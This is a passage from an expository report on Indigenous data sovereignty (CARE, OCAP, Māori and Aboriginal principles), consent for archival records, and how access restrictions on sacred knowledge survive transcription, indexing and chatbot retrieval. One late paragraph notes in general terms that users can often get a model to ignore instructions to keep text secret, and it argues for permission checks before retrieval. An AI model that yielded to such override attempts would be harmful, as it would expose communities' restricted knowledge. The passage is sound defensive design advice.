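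Each principle has three sub-principles, and *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2022) prints them in full. Under collective benefit, people who build data systems must design them so that Indigenous peoples benefit from the data. Governments and institutions have to help communities use the data themselves, and those communities should receive a fair share of any value that comes from it. If a university publishes articles based on machine transcripts of a community's letters, the community should at least receive the transcripts.

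The CARE principle of authority to control covers both opening and closing records. Indigenous peoples have "collective and individual rights to free, prior, and informed consent" when others collect and use their data, and may write their own protocols for consent. But institutions must also make the data available to the nations it concerns, so that they can govern themselves. A national archive would breach this principle if it put a sacred story online without consent, or if it closed its land files to everyone, including the First Nations whose land it was.

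Under the responsibility principle, anyone who works with the data has to show publicly how their work benefits the people concerned, help those people build their own skills and equipment, and find resources for work in Indigenous languages. Canada's national archives and its partner CRKN promised to check the Indian Affairs letterbooks for sensitive content but seem never to have published the result, which falls short of this standard.

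Under the ethics principle, the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples come first at every stage, and the people concerned judge what counts as harm. To guide future use, a record's metadata (the descriptive information attached to it) should state where the data came from, why it was collected and any limits on reuse, including limits on consent.

One part of the ethics principle fits archives badly. Under the drafters' definition, ethical data do not stigmatise Indigenous peoples or portray them in terms of deficit. An Indian agent's letters often do both, and an archivist can add context to them but cannot honestly rewrite them. The drafters seem to have been thinking of people who create new data.

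### Why CARE stands beside FAIR

CARE's drafters were responding to the FAIR principles, which researchers published in 2016 to make scientific data easier for other people and their software to use. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. They objected that FAIR covers only the properties of the data and leaves out history and unequal power. A school register with a permanent catalogue number, a standard file format and a clear licence could do well on FAIR even if nobody had ever spoken to the families named in it.

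FAIR data need not be open, as Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021) point out in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, so the CARE and FAIR principles are compatible. A sealed file can still have a good public description and clear instructions for requesting it. Good description also makes CARE easier to follow, since an archivist who does not know which nation a notebook came from cannot consult that nation.

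A researcher can usually check alone whether a dataset is FAIR, but following CARE means talking to people for as long as they need. In 2021 there was no process for checking whether a project met the CARE principles. The Collaboratory for Indigenous Data Governance, an Indigenous data research group, has since published a CARE Data Maturity Model to guide outside institutions.

In the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), Riley Taitingfong, Carroll and others settled two points that matter to archives. CARE is a minimum standard, so where a community has its own rules, those rules come first. It also applies to data collected in the past. Without this second point, CARE would cover few of the Indigenous records in archives, because archives acquired most of them long before the principles existed.

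### OCAP and the Māori and Australian principles

CARE's drafters built on earlier work. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP in 1998. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022), all First Nations own the principles together, and the centre has looked after them since 2010. Maiam nayri Wingara, an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander collective, set out its principles in June 2018. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, published a summary of its principles that October, a few weeks before the Gaborone workshop.

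The table compares the four on points that an archive would have to settle before it processed a collection.

| | OCAP | Te Mana Raraunga | Maiam nayri Wingara | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | First Nations in Canada | Māori | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples | Indigenous peoples everywhere |
| Ownership | The community owns its information collectively | In the definitions, but not among the six principles | A right to exercise ownership | Not mentioned |
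| Where data are kept | In the First Nation's physical control | In New Zealand whenever possible | Indigenous control of infrastructure | No rule |
| Consent and refusal | Control over every stage of research | Free, prior and informed consent for all data | A right not to take part | Free, prior and informed consent, individual and collective |

If an archive in Wellington wanted a company in the United States to transcribe letters written in Māori, CARE would require the agreement of the iwi concerned and a plan for how they would benefit, but it would not restrict where the company kept the files. Under Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), the archive would look for a New Zealand server first. If the letters came from a First Nation, OCAP would go further and have the nation hold a copy itself.

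The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Understanding OCAP®* explains this emphasis on possession by describing physical control as the means by which a people can assert and protect its ownership. A nation that owns a transcript in principle but needs a company's permission to open it has very little control over it.

Who holds a collection can matter even to people who want everyone to have access to it. In June 2022, Belarde-Lewis, Littletree and colleagues held a workshop at the University of Washington with 24 Indigenous scholars, language experts, librarians and others, which they describe in *Centering Relationality and CARE for Stewardship of Indigenous Research Data* (2024). One scholar described an elected tribal leader who wanted a university to return recordings in his people's language. He was happy for everybody to hear the songs, but he wanted them to come from the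 tribe.

In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports that the Māori technologist Amber Craig describes information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, that people look after rather than own. This distinction could affect whether a collection of stories is sold to an AI company. An owner may sell if the price is good, but a guardian also has to answer to ancestors and descendants.

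Maiam nayri Wingara's principles, which more than forty Indigenous delegates endorsed in Canberra in June 2018, are unusually clear about refusal. The *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (2018), by Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute, states that communities may decline to join data projects that conflict with the principles. Communities also decide which of their data need active governance, so a community can choose to govern its ceremonial records but not its old shop accounts.

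Despite these differences, *It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) found the same concerns in CARE and in the Māori and Australian principles: respect, long-term relationships, shared control and a fair distribution of benefits. An archive could reasonably begin with CARE and then find out which local rules apply.

More than one set of principles may apply to the same page. OCAP belongs to First Nations, but Métis and Inuit children also attended residential schools, so one register can list children from all three peoples. *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* describes the principles the Métis now have for health research and data. The Māori principles also have a counterpart for algorithms, Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), which could apply to a model trained on Māori letters.

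### Consent for records that already exist

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that people give without pressure, before the act, with full knowledge and the power to refuse. For most archival records, the time to ask for prior consent passed long ago. A collector could give a museum his notebooks and any copyright he held in them, but not the storytellers' permission to publish their stories if he had never asked for it. Belarde-Lewis and colleagues observe that outside researchers and institutions often controlled such material without any relationship with the community through which they could have obtained consent.

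Communities can still give or refuse consent before each new use of a record, even though it is too late for anyone to consent to how the record was collected. An archive that plans to run its notebooks through recognition software can ask the community first, which the original collector failed to do.

The archive needs to ask for consent to each use separately, because the uses have different consequences. A scan of a Lakota story is useful mainly to people who read Lakota, while an English translation opens it to anyone who reads English. Training a model on the story may help the community read the rest of the collection or help a company sell a product. A family that agreed to scanning in 1995 could not have been informed about language models, so its agreement does not reasonably cover them.

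Even "training" covers too much for a single consent question. Many people who would gladly allow nine transcribed pages to be used to train a small Lakota model might refuse to let a company train a general-purpose chatbot on the same pages. A consent form could ask separately about training a model that stays with the collection and training any other model.

Consent also has to be renewable. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to librarians in British Columbia, Kozar (2025) recommends "dynamic consent", in which a community reviews its permissions regularly and gives new ones for particular events. Obvious examples would be a change of software company or the release of the first program that can translate a given language. Kozar also wants agreements to share control of records with institutions to give communities a veto. She gives no results from an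 archive that has tried these recommendations, and regular reviews would clearly take someone a lot of time.

People need to be able to withdraw their consent. This works well while the archive holds the only copies and can delete the scans, transcript and index, but it works badly once the text is on the open web. *IKTRACE (2026)* mentions that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which bars unauthorised data mining, demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it. Such a project depends on each repository to cooperate, and it can only write to the repositories it knows about.

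When an archive cannot establish who gave what permission, Te Mana Raraunga calls for stronger governance to balance the weak consent. For a box of unsigned stories, this might mean giving a community committee the final decision on every new use.

### One Lakota project, step by step

Turning CARE into questions for a particular collection exposes some gaps in the principles. The table matches five such questions with the closest part of the CARE text.

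| Step | Question | Nearest part of CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Who may approve the copying? | Individual and collective consent |
| Transcription | Who owns the transcript? | Right to govern data; ownership not mentioned |
| Training | Who may train software on it, and who keeps the model? | Future use |
| Benefit | Who profits? | Equitable outcomes |
| Withdrawal | Who can have it deleted? | Right to govern data; deletion not mentioned |

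The Lakota study makes a good test, because Wright and colleagues took CARE seriously and explained many of their choices.

The Deloria pages are in the public domain, so the team needed no legal permission to scan them. They discussed their plans with people who work on Lakota revitalisation and education, and chose to automate transcription partly because of those conversations. They also thank Elliot Bannister and Nacole Walker of the Iyápi Program at Standing Rock for advice on current transcription practice. This is real consultation, but advice about transcription is not approval to scan, and the paper's main text mentions no formal decision by a tribal government.

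The main text does not identify an owner for the transcripts or the scans. In practice, whoever has the files will decide what happens to them, so OCAP's principle of possession would be a useful addition. The team could satisfy it by giving a complete copy to a Lakota institution.

The team's own models run locally, but for comparison the researchers also trained a model on Transkribus, the commercial service that Lakota transcribers already use. Transkribus keeps its customers' models, so it presumably still has one trained on Deloria's typescripts. This may not bother the community partners, who already upload pages to the service, but people should hear about such side effects before they agree to a study.

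**Benefit.** Nobody appears to be selling anything. The researchers gain a publication, and Lakota transcribers gain a method that makes about a third as many mistakes as the trained commercial service when people draw the line boxes by hand. How much the community will benefit depends on whether it receives the trained models and scans and whether the planned tribal archive opens.

The paper's main text doesn't give anyone the right to have the material deleted, although deletion would be unusually easy. Deleting the numbers the team added to each model would remove what that model had learned from the pages. If a family objected to a single story, the team could retrain on the other pages with little effort. The examples printed in the paper can't be withdrawn.

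A short written agreement could have settled all the open points. It would have been easiest to write before the first scan, when the community could still have stopped the project.

### Withholding pages that anyone may publish

Wright and colleagues withheld the Lakota pages, apart from brief examples, because some tribal members wanted them kept from the general public. They also cite the CARE principles and their discussions with community partners.

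Researchers who build recognition software normally publish their test data so that others can check the results and try to improve on them. Without access to the Lakota pages, nobody outside the team can check the error rates or show that another method works better on the same material. The loss is limited because the main lessons about training on a few pages and finding lines of text can be tested on other languages.

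A more serious objection is that withholding the pages achieves little. Deloria published many Lakota stories in a book that is still in print, and anyone who finds the typescripts may legally scan them again. Belarde-Lewis and colleagues report that Native communities reject the argument that their cultural material is free to use because it is already public. The argument is also weak in practice, because a library book reaches one reader at a time, whereas a clean digital text with word-by-word translations is almost ideal training material for a language model.

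It is less clear whose wishes the team followed. The researchers refer to "tribal members", but other members might well prefer open publication, which would help descendants who live far from any tribal archive. Still, waiting makes sense when people disagree and nobody has settled the matter, because the team can publish the pages later if the community decides to, but could never take them back.

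### Ten questions for companies

The Lakota team could negotiate with people it knew, but large companies collect text and recordings in hundreds of languages at once. Indigenous language workers have begun to ask these companies directly how they obtain consent. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, with Pine, issued the current version of their statement on AI in June 2026. Its contributors include Keoni Mahelona of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media.

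The statement accuses AI developers of a "smash-and-grab" approach to data. Its main example is Meta, which built speech software for four Indigenous languages of Canada. Meta got the recordings from the publisher Faith Comes By Hearing, apparently in breach of the publisher's terms, and without the speakers' knowledge or consent. Because Meta released the models under an open licence, anyone can reuse them. Communities also fear that someone will imitate the voices of members who have died.

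The statement ends with ten sets of questions, which in brief are:

1. What do you intend to do with the technology, and how do you obtain consent before you build and publish it?
2. Where did your data come from, and how do you treat material that counts as public domain?
3. What are your policies on finding data and building Indigenous language models, given that Meta consulted no speakers?
4. How do your policies fit OCAP, FAIR and CARE?
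5. Do you build long-term relationships with communities, or consult them project by project?
6. Who tests your models, and do the speakers involved have their community's authority to share or verify its information?
7. Who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks?
8. What prevents you from releasing a bad model, and what happens if a community objects?
9. Do you pay communities enough and share the benefits with them?
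10. What has your company done for Indigenous languages since 2019?

The question about the public domain is the most important one for archives. A company that trained a model on Deloria's typescripts might be within the law and still have no good answer to it. The question about speakers' authority also matters, because a company could hire one fluent speaker and present that person's involvement as the community's consent.

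The questions would be stronger with one about deletion. Companies can easily answer them vaguely and have no obligation to reply. An archive choosing a transcription service is in a better position because it can require written answers before signing and put them in the contract.

Pine and the two organisations also want community collaborators to own data and models entirely, and companies to release nothing openly without clear consent from a community language authority. Ownership goes beyond CARE, and it is hard to apply to a model like the Lakota one because a community can own the parameters added by training on its pages, but someone else owns the underlying model. Communities could still choose open release, and many would. In the survey by Mager and colleagues, Indigenous language workers generally wanted open access to research results.

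Communities get advice as well: do not rush into partnerships, examine requests for data carefully, and consider closing some language data to the public.

### Can principles bind anyone?

None of these texts is a law, and an archive can endorse CARE without changing its practices. In New Zealand, where the Māori principles have existed for years, *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty (2026)* reports that there are still few policies upholding Māori rights in the data universities collect.

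The principles become binding when someone with power writes them into a rule. Native nations in the United States have done this through tribal research codes, some of which make all data from a study the property of the tribe. Researchers must accept this to work there. The codes also have some effect outside tribal lands. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, requires researchers to put genetic data into shared databases except where tribal law forbids it. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless found that some journal editors had asked researchers to deposit genetic data despite the researchers' agreements with tribes.

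A tribe's research code works because researchers need the tribe's cooperation. It is much weaker for pages that left the community a century ago and are now held in a distant city, because the archive can go ahead without asking. About 78% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native also live outside tribal lands, where the extent of a tribe's oversight is uncertain.

For old collections, CARE depends mainly on archives' own policies, funders' conditions and contracts with software companies. Copyright and other laws add less than many people expect. But even though CARE is voluntary, it gives a community a standard to cite when an archive says it did not know what was expected.

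### Who speaks for a people

The tribal council may not be the right body to ask for permission, although archivists often assume it is. At a workshop run by Belarde-Lewis and colleagues, one Native scholar described recording Cherokee ecological knowledge with an elder and the elder's family. When a librarian asked whether the tribe had a place to keep the material, the scholar replied that it was family knowledge, and that "cultural knowledge and governmental bodies are two different things". Some tribal members thought that real authority lay with the ceremonial grounds, and that the elected government cared more about revenue.

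None of the four sets of principles includes a procedure for settling such disputes. Letting the archive use its own judgement, as some people who consider consent unworkable propose, would give the decision to the one party that certainly has no claim to speak for the community. Archives already deal with heirs who quarrel over an author's papers without ignoring them.

An archive can start by using the document itself to work out whom to consult. If a notebook names the storyteller, the archive can look for the family, and if it describes a ceremony, the people responsible for that ceremony should have a say. The council is the right body to consult about a treaty file. Cooper and colleagues also recommend working through representative organisations such as language centres, which know whom to ask and are harder for a university to pressure than one person. If claimants still disagree,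 the archive can keep access restricted while they talk. This favours whoever objects, so the archive should tell everyone involved when it will reconsider the question.

Several peoples may have an interest in the same record, so one community's decision to share it can expose something that its neighbours keep private. At the workshop, a curator who works with a community of the Kwakwaka'wakw, the peoples who speak Kwak'wala, showed a video of a historical ceremony that the community does not mind people seeing. A librarian from another tribe asked how the project would deal with communities that have their own protocols for such material, and the curator agreed to discuss this with the book's Native co-authors.

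The reverse problem is probably more common in government files. Suppose a letter discusses one First Nation's reserve boundary and, on the next page, another nation's banned ceremony. If the second nation refuses publication, the first could lose evidence for a land claim. The archive can avoid this by granting access without publication, giving the claimants the boundary passage and keeping the account of the ceremony closed. CARE supports both nations here, since authority to control data includes a right to obtain them as well as to restrict them.

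This conflict is harder to resolve when it involves residential school survivors. Under Te Mana Raraunga's principles, collective rights will sometimes prevail over individual ones, including privacy rights. Applied carelessly to school records, this could let a nation's leaders block a survivor's access to her own file. That would be a bad reading of the principles. The same passage refers to balancing rights, CARE recognises both individual and collective consent, and OCAP likens a community's ownership of its information to a person's ownership of their own.

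A nation therefore has good grounds to decide whether a school's records go online, but not whether a survivor may read what officials wrote about her. When files also name other children, staff can search them for her and give her the parts that concern her. Some cases will still be difficult, such as when a survivor wants to publish her whole file, including the names of classmates who want nobody to know they were there.

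### Too many requests

Seeking consent creates work, and most of it falls on communities. *The CARE Principles and the Reuse, Sharing, and Curation of Indigenous Data* (Gupta, Martindale and colleagues, 2023) describes how this already happens in archaeology, where British Columbia's First Nations receive more requests to assess archaeological permits than they have the money and staff to handle. If every archive with a recognition program also sent consent requests, the offices that are supposed to exercise control would be overwhelmed.

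Reviewing large collections page by page is not feasible. CRKN's first batch of Indian Affairs letterbooks had about 600,000 pages. At one minute a page, one person working full time and handling no other requests would need about five years to review them.

Communities can save time by setting rules for each type of record. A nation might allow transcription of all land correspondence, require a conversation about anything that mentions ceremonies, and refuse outside use of medical records. The archive would then have to sort the pages, which software could help with if it ran on the archive's own machines. Neighbouring nations could also share one office to handle routine requests.

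The archive should do as much of the preparation as it can. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *Indigenous Data Governance & Universities Communiqué* (2023) calls on universities to identify the Indigenous data they already hold. An archive that has done this can send a nation one list of records instead of fifty separate enquiries. It can also pay for the reviewer's time, which would fit CARE's requirement to build communities' capacity.

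Some letters asking for consent will still get no answer. An archive should not treat silence as consent, since the only person who handles such letters may be on leave. Nor should it treat silence as a permanent refusal and forget the collection. Until someone replies, it can look after the pages, list them in its catalogue without revealing private details, and ask again later.

### When refusal leaves pages unread

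Paper crumbles and ink fades, so a community that refuses scanning may lose the pages altogether. Most Lakota speakers are also elders, so if transcription waits twenty years, far fewer people will be able to correct the transcripts.

The archive can avoid much of this loss by separating preservation from use. It can scan a notebook and give the files to the community, keeping either a locked copy or none, without running any software on them. The community can decide about transcription when it is ready. If an elder who can read the notebook is willing, she might record a reading that stays with her family.

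Some communities will refuse even that, and the pages may then disappear. Historians will feel the loss, and so may the community's own grandchildren, who had no say in the decision. But consent requires the freedom to refuse, and a community may have decided that it would rather lose a text than let strangers read it.

Refusal is unlikely to be the main reason pages go unread. The collections described so far have mostly gone unread for lack of money, staff or software that could read them. Carroll and colleagues regret that researchers also leave Indigenous data aside because they do not know where the data came from or are unsure about approaching Indigenous people. Tracing a notebook's origins and writing to the likely family would address both problems, and the family may want the pages read.

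## Sacred and restricted knowledge inside the archive

A community may be happy for people to read most of a collection but want part of it left alone, often knowledge with its own rules about who may see or hear it, and when. Archivists call these rules access protocols. Most are far older than the archive, and many collectors ignored them or never heard of them. To respect them, an archive has to find out where they apply, which is hard because a rule may cover only one song on a recording or one paragraph on a page.

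### Who may know, and when

Communities keep the contents of restricted knowledge to themselves, but some of their members have publicly explained how the restrictions work. *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander protocols for libraries, archives and information services* (Byrne, Garwood and colleagues, 1995) quotes Galarrwuy Yunupingu, a Yolngu leader from northern Australia, who said in 1986 that there are things children cannot learn, that "there is information that is restricted even to adults", and that some knowledge is only for certain people.

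In 2016 two tribal historians from Maine, Donald Soctomah of the Passamaquoddy and James Francis of the Penobscot, spoke at the Library of Congress about their peoples' songs and stories. *Toward slow archives* (Christen and Anderson, 2019) reports their remarks and describes how Warumungu people from central Australia visited national archives in 2001 and found images of dead community members on display.

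| The rule depends on | What people have said in public | What a website would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation or standing | Some knowledge is closed to children, and some to most adults | What the user is entitled to learn |
| Gender | Some Passamaquoddy songs are only for men, others only for women | The user's gender |
| Occasion | Some Passamaquoddy songs are only for certain ceremonies | Why the user is listening |
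| Family | A Penobscot family may want to share a story only with relatives | Who the user's relatives are |
| Season | Penobscot families passed on their stories in winter | The date |
| Mourning | Images of the dead distressed Warumungu visitors | Who has died, and how the user is related to them |

Francis described winter as the time for stories but did not say that telling them in summer is wrong. Some other peoples have a rule against it.

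An account on an archive's website usually holds a name, an email address and a password, which are almost no help with the questions in the last column. Someone who works for the community can often answer them immediately because she knows the person asking for access. The rules also apply to the people who process the records. If only men may hear a song, a woman who listens to it to correct the transcript breaks the rule, even if the archive never publishes the transcript.

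Restricted material is usually a small part of a collection. At the American Philosophical Society (APS), a Philadelphia library with one of the largest collections on Indigenous languages of the Americas, about 10% of the audio and less than 1% of the manuscripts are restricted (Carpenter 2019, *Archival Initiatives for the Indigenous Collections at the American Philosophical Society*). The share is larger at the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS), where about a quarter of the unpublished sound and film and just over 10% of the manuscripts carried restrictions in 2014, often because the content was secret, sacred or personal (AIATSIS 2018, *Access and Use Policy*). AIATSIS had funded many of the researchers who made this material, and few of them expected the public to see it. Both sets of figures count only the restricted material that staff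 had found so far.

Restricted passages often sit among ordinary ones because collectors recorded whatever came up that day. For example, the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded a wax cylinder in Maine on 15 March 1890. Its Library of Congress catalogue entry, *Passamaquoddy numerals from 1 to 20*, lists numbers, a counting-out rhyme and the days of the week, followed by a funeral song in the last 23 seconds. The Passamaquoddy tribe has agreed to let the Library put the recording online. If the tribe ever wanted a separate rule for the song, closing the whole file would also remove two minutes of material that suits a language class.

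### Archives write their own rules

Australian librarians wrote some of the earliest guidance on restricted material. Under the 1995 protocols of Byrne and colleagues, an item is secret or sacred if the community it concerns considers it so. Published items can still qualify, because some Aboriginal people told secrets to researchers they respected without realising that the researchers would print them. The protocols recommend that libraries search their existing holdings for such material and provide viewing rooms with limited access.

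The 1995 protocols appeared before most archives had much online. A 2012 update added that libraries should keep secret and sacred items off their websites and out of their online catalogues. It also encouraged libraries to digitise material so they could return it to communities.

The First Archivist Circle's *Protocols for Native American Archival Materials* (2007) borrow from the Australian text, with permission. Nineteen archivists, librarians and scholars, including people from fifteen Indigenous communities, met in Arizona in 2006 and wrote them. The *Protocols* advise archives to consult communities before allowing access to sensitive material, and cite as a model a 1991 agreement between the Hopi Tribe and the Cline Library in Flagstaff. The library needs written permission from the Hopi Cultural Preservation Office to reproduce sensitive images of ceremonies or put them online, but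 visitors can still look at them in the library.

The Hopi agreement distinguishes looking from copying, which matters for AI because text recognition always starts with a copy. An archive with a rule like the Cline Library's would need permission to scan a restricted page for the software, even if the software ran on the archive's own computer and nobody else saw the result.

The 2007 Protocols, which the Society of American Archivists did not endorse until August 2018, now look too lenient on one point. They let an archive give access if a community does not reply to a good-faith request for consultation. That was a reasonable compromise when access meant one researcher reading at a desk, but it is a poor basis for transcribing a whole collection and publishing the text.

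The APS adopted its own protocols in 2014, after years of working with Native communities. Carpenter, its curator of Native American materials, describes how staff first tried to identify sensitive Cherokee manuscripts themselves. The manuscripts were in the Cherokee syllabary, with only brief English descriptions by white anthropologists. In October 2013 a delegation of elders from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians came to Philadelphia and corrected the staff's list, identifying which manuscripts were private and clearing others that staff had restricted for no reason.

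The library marks restricted manuscripts by the folder, with notices in the online guide to the collection, on the folder and on the spine of the box. Researchers may read the pages in the building but not photograph them. Some communities would also like the library to stop people from reading certain pages, and Carpenter expects to discuss this as the rules develop.

Researchers have kept using the Indigenous collections despite the restrictions. Requests grew by 30% to 40% a year between 2011 and 2015 and then more than doubled in a year, mainly because the library had described the material better and staff had visited communities. About two thirds of the requests came from Indigenous people and organisations. Publishing the rules also helped, because some nations had hesitated to mention sacred material for fear that it would delay their requests for copies.

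Restriction can still go too far. *The New Protectionism* (Thieberger, Aird and colleagues, 2024), by a group of Indigenous and non-Indigenous scholars, argues that Australian institutions increasingly close all material about Indigenous people until somebody approves access. Michael Aird, who studies old photographs of Aboriginal people from south-east Queensland, found that pictures catalogued as Western Australian had been taken in Brisbane. If the museums had required permission from the community named in the catalogue, he would have had to ask people on the wrong side of the continent, and the Queensland families might never have learned of the photographs.

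This is a strong argument against closing whole collections by default, since descendants often lose the most. It is a weaker argument for putting text online, because Aird needed to see the photographs himself, which didn't require anyone to publish them.

### Mukurtu and Traditional Knowledge Labels

After the 2001 visits, Kimberly Christen of Washington State University and Warumungu elders began planning an archive that would follow Warumungu rules. An early version was almost complete in 2007. It grew into Mukurtu, free software that communities elsewhere now also use.

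Each community using Mukurtu writes its own access protocols, which might limit an item to a family, to women or to the whole nation. Staff then attach a protocol to each item, and no item is public until someone decides to make it so. Several communities can also add their own descriptions to the same item, each with its own protocol. Francis told the Library of Congress audience that Penobscot people can use Mukurtu to share a story with only their own family or with the whole nation.

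Mukurtu's designers deliberately left out an open API, which would let other programs collect a site's contents automatically. A community's staff choose what to export. Mukurtu can apply a protocol only within its own site, so an archive that receives an exported file has to apply the protocol with its own system.

Communities use TK Labels for the many records that other institutions hold. The Labels come from Local Contexts, a nonprofit that Christen founded with Jane Anderson of New York University, and there were eighteen in 2019. Each has a fixed icon, but the community writes the accompanying text, which can name the people a record comes from, give a contact, state that a song is for women or initiates, or ask that nobody use the record commercially.

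The Passamaquoddy used both tools to regain some control over Fewkes's recordings. He had spent three days in Calais, Maine, testing a phonograph he planned to take to the Southwest. The 31 surviving cylinders are the oldest known field recordings of their kind, according to the Library of Congress' *Ancestral Voices*. Harvard's Peabody Museum gave them to the Library in the 1970s. The Passamaquoddy learned about them only in the 1980s, and discovered that the public had been able to hear sacred material for years, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Maine Atlas*.

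In May 2016 a Library employee brought the digitised recordings to Calais on hard drives. *Decolonizing Attribution* (Anderson and Christen 2019) describes how an elder, Gracie Davis, began singing along to a trading song her sister had taught her. The tribe then decided to correct the credits before setting rules for access. The records named Fewkes as the author and Harvard as a legal owner, and gave the tribe no authority over its own songs. The tribe's Mukurtu site opened in September 2018.

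The tribe has chosen three Labels for the recording of numbers and weekdays. One concerns how to credit the Passamaquoddy, another permits educational use, and the third is *Ma yut monuwasiw*, "this is not sold". The Library lists them in the catalogue's rights information field and says that the tribe "requests" that users follow them.

The Labels are requests. Nothing technical stops anyone from playing a recording, or a company from ignoring "this is not sold". Christen and Anderson openly acknowledged this, and designed the Labels as an educational and social tool that would work without copyright, because communities seldom own it in old recordings. An honest user can learn from the Labels whom to ask, information that most catalogues never included.

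A Label has more force when the institution holding the record has promised to act on it. In May 2018 the Penobscot Nation and the University of Maine signed an agreement that formalised about ten years of cooperation. According to the University of Maine's *UMaine and Penobscot Nation to sign MOU*, the nation would work with the university's library on guidelines for using and circulating Penobscot material, and the library would adopt Penobscot Labels. An agreement like this could also cover transcription and translation.

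### One notebook page, from scan to chatbot

On one page of a hypothetical 1931 notebook, a collector wrote down the price of a basket, something a woman told him, and directions to the next house. She told him on condition that only her own family hear it, and only in winter. Her descendants tell the archive about the condition, and an archivist adds it to the notebook's catalogue entry.

A photograph of a page includes any restricted paragraph on it, but the rule restricting that paragraph is in the catalogue. The image's file name is only a number. The archivist can attach a Label to the file, but a Label will not hide the paragraph. To publish the rest of the page, she has to black out the paragraph on the public copy.

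If the software works from the original image, it cuts the restricted paragraph into strips and transcribes it like any other text. The transcript does not include the restriction, because a plain text file has no place for it unless somebody marks where the paragraph begins and ends.

If the software works from the blacked-out copy, the paragraph is safe, but a model might write its own paragraph where the black box is, and a reader could take it for the family's knowledge. In tests by Gardella and colleagues, most models filled unreadable patches with plausible words. Cutting the page into two images, one above the box and one below, would avoid this risk.

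**The search index.** An index built from the full transcript lists every word with its page number, including the words of the restricted paragraph, but again does not carry over the restriction. Hiding the page is not enough, because many websites show a few words on either side of a match. Even a website that shows only the number of matches can reveal the text, because a patient user could search for a phrase, add one word at a time, and keep each word that still brings up a match.

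The program adds the woman's name, and perhaps the name of a place she mentioned, to a table with columns for the name, its type and the page, but none for conditions on their use. If the place is sacred, the next program may add its map coordinates. The woman's name might be harmless in the list of basket sellers, but linking it to the paragraph shows which family holds the knowledge.

An English translation is a new file that many more people can read, so somebody has to add any access rule again. If the collector wrote down a speaker's instruction to use the material only in winter and the program mistranslates it, the translated page loses its only statement of the rule. Seasonal rules are especially difficult to keep because a copy that a relative properly downloads in January will still open in July.

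To prepare the collection for a chatbot, a program usually cuts the transcripts into chunks of a few hundred words and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When somebody asks a question, the program finds the chunks whose numbers are most similar to the question's and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

Our page is short, so it probably forms a single chunk. If a user asks what baskets cost in 1931, the program will give the model the restricted paragraph as well, and the model may use it. The answer will be a paraphrase, perhaps mixed with material from other notebooks, and will have no Label. Terri Janke, an Indigenous lawyer in Australia, makes a related point in *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* (2026), where she argues that using AI to produce text compromises the protocols a writer should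 follow.

Instructing the model to keep a restricted paragraph secret is weak protection, because users can often get a model to ignore its instructions. The program has to check the user's permission before it selects any chunks, so that the model never receives text the user isn't allowed to see. This works only if the archive marked the paragraph as restricted at the transcript stage and split the chunks at the paragraph's boundaries.

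So no step passes the rule on automatically. Ordinary database design can preserve it by having each new piece of data keep a reference to its source passage and inherit that passage's rule until a person decides otherwise. In *ETHICS Framework*, a 2026 guide for archives that turn records into data, Rogers, Rae and Santana Arroyo already ask archives to make every data point traceable to its original document, though mainly so that users can check it.

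The simplest arrangement is to make two copies at the start. The public copy leaves out the paragraph, and every later program works only from that copy. The family receives the complete page and can transcribe or translate it.

### Can software find the restricted passages?

The descendants in this example told the archive which paragraph to protect. Nobody has done this for most pages, and an archive with a million scans may be tempted to use software to look for the sensitive parts. There seem to be no published tests of how well any program finds restricted Indigenous knowledge.

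In the closest thing to a test, Cherokee elders checked the APS's list and found errors of both kinds, though the archivists who made it knew the collection well. Carpenter gives no count of the errors, but the cause is clear enough. The archivists could not read the language and had no authority to judge what was private. A language model would have the same problems. It may understand English field notes, but models understand many Indigenous languages poorly or not at all, and no model can know from a story alone that a particular family tells it only in winter.

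A program that flags sensitive material by searching for warning words would be easy to build but would work badly. The 2007 Protocols list material that may be sensitive, including music, oral histories, village sites, and personal or family information. A program that flagged everything on the list would flag most of an anthropologist's papers. It would also miss warning words that the recognition software had misread.

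Even a much better program would miss some restricted pages. If a collection had 100,000 pages, 1,000 of them containing something restricted, a program that wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary pages would produce 4,950 false alarms.

| Restricted pages the program finds | Restricted pages it misses | Pages people would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 5,750 |
| 95% | 50 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 10 | 5,940 |

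At a minute a page, checking the 5,900 flagged pages would take about a hundred hours, against nearly 1,700 for the whole collection. But if the archive then published every unflagged page, it would publish 50 restricted pages even if the program had found 95% of the restricted material. Those mistakes are harder to undo than false alarms, which can be corrected in an afternoon, because a page that has been online for a week may have been copied anywhere.

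Calculating figures like these for a real program requires a set of pages on which the community has marked the restricted passages. That set would be a collection of secrets, and so would the examples needed to train the program. This may be why there are no published tests. A community could run its own test on its own machines and publish only the scores.

The software also has to read a page to flag it. Some communities may not mind a program reading a page on an offline computer, as long as no person sees the text. Others may feel that making the transcript at all breaks the rule. An archive cannot decide this for them, so it has to ask before it runs the program, even though the program was meant to identify which pages to ask about.

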